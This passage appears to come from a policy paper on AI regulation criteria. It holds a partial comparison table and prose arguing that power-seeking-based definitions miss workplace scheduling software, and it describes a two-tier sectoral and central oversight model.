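| Advanced capability in human hands | No | No | No | No | Yes, if skilled enough | Control over who uses it and why |
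| Slow build-up of harm | No | Only together with others | Only together with others | Only together with others | Perhaps alone | Monitoring across companies and sectors |
| Long runs of unsupervised actions | No, given long experience | No | Partly; managers decide on discipline | Yes | Yes | A limit on actions without approval |
| Listed area of use | No | Probably not | Yes, if it counts as AI | Yes, if it uses riders' behaviour | Yes, if it assigns work that way | Documentation, risk management and human oversight |
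| Faults that those harmed cannot correct | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Stress tests, injury data and a right to explanations |

Criteria based on power-seeking, agency, broad optimization or advanced capability include general-purpose agents but exclude nearly every system in the record. They suit people who want to prevent a loss of control over AI, because no crew-scheduling solver will cause one. But a labour inspector or an aviation regulator who relied on them would wrongly conclude that Amazon's and IndiGo's software needed no attention.

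The broader criterion fits the record better, as expected, since it was drawn from these cases. But it would also cover plenty of ordinary software, such as Comair's counter, which was brittle and had thousands of people depending on it but involved no AI. This may be a reason to regulate such harms through aviation, labour and data protection law, as most of the authorities in these cases did, rather than through a definition of dangerous AI.

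A broader criterion would also give regulators more systems to inspect. If it covers 5,000 systems and a regulator can inspect 50 a year, each system gets an inspection once a century. Putting a few very capable agents in the same queue as thousands of rostering programs could leave the agents unexamined when it matters most. Kasirzadeh's proposal avoids this with two levels of oversight. Regulators in each sector would watch for harm that builds up and share what they find, while a central body would oversee the most advanced AI. Under that arrangement, someone would be responsible for checking Amazon's rate system even if it did not resemble a power-seeking agent.
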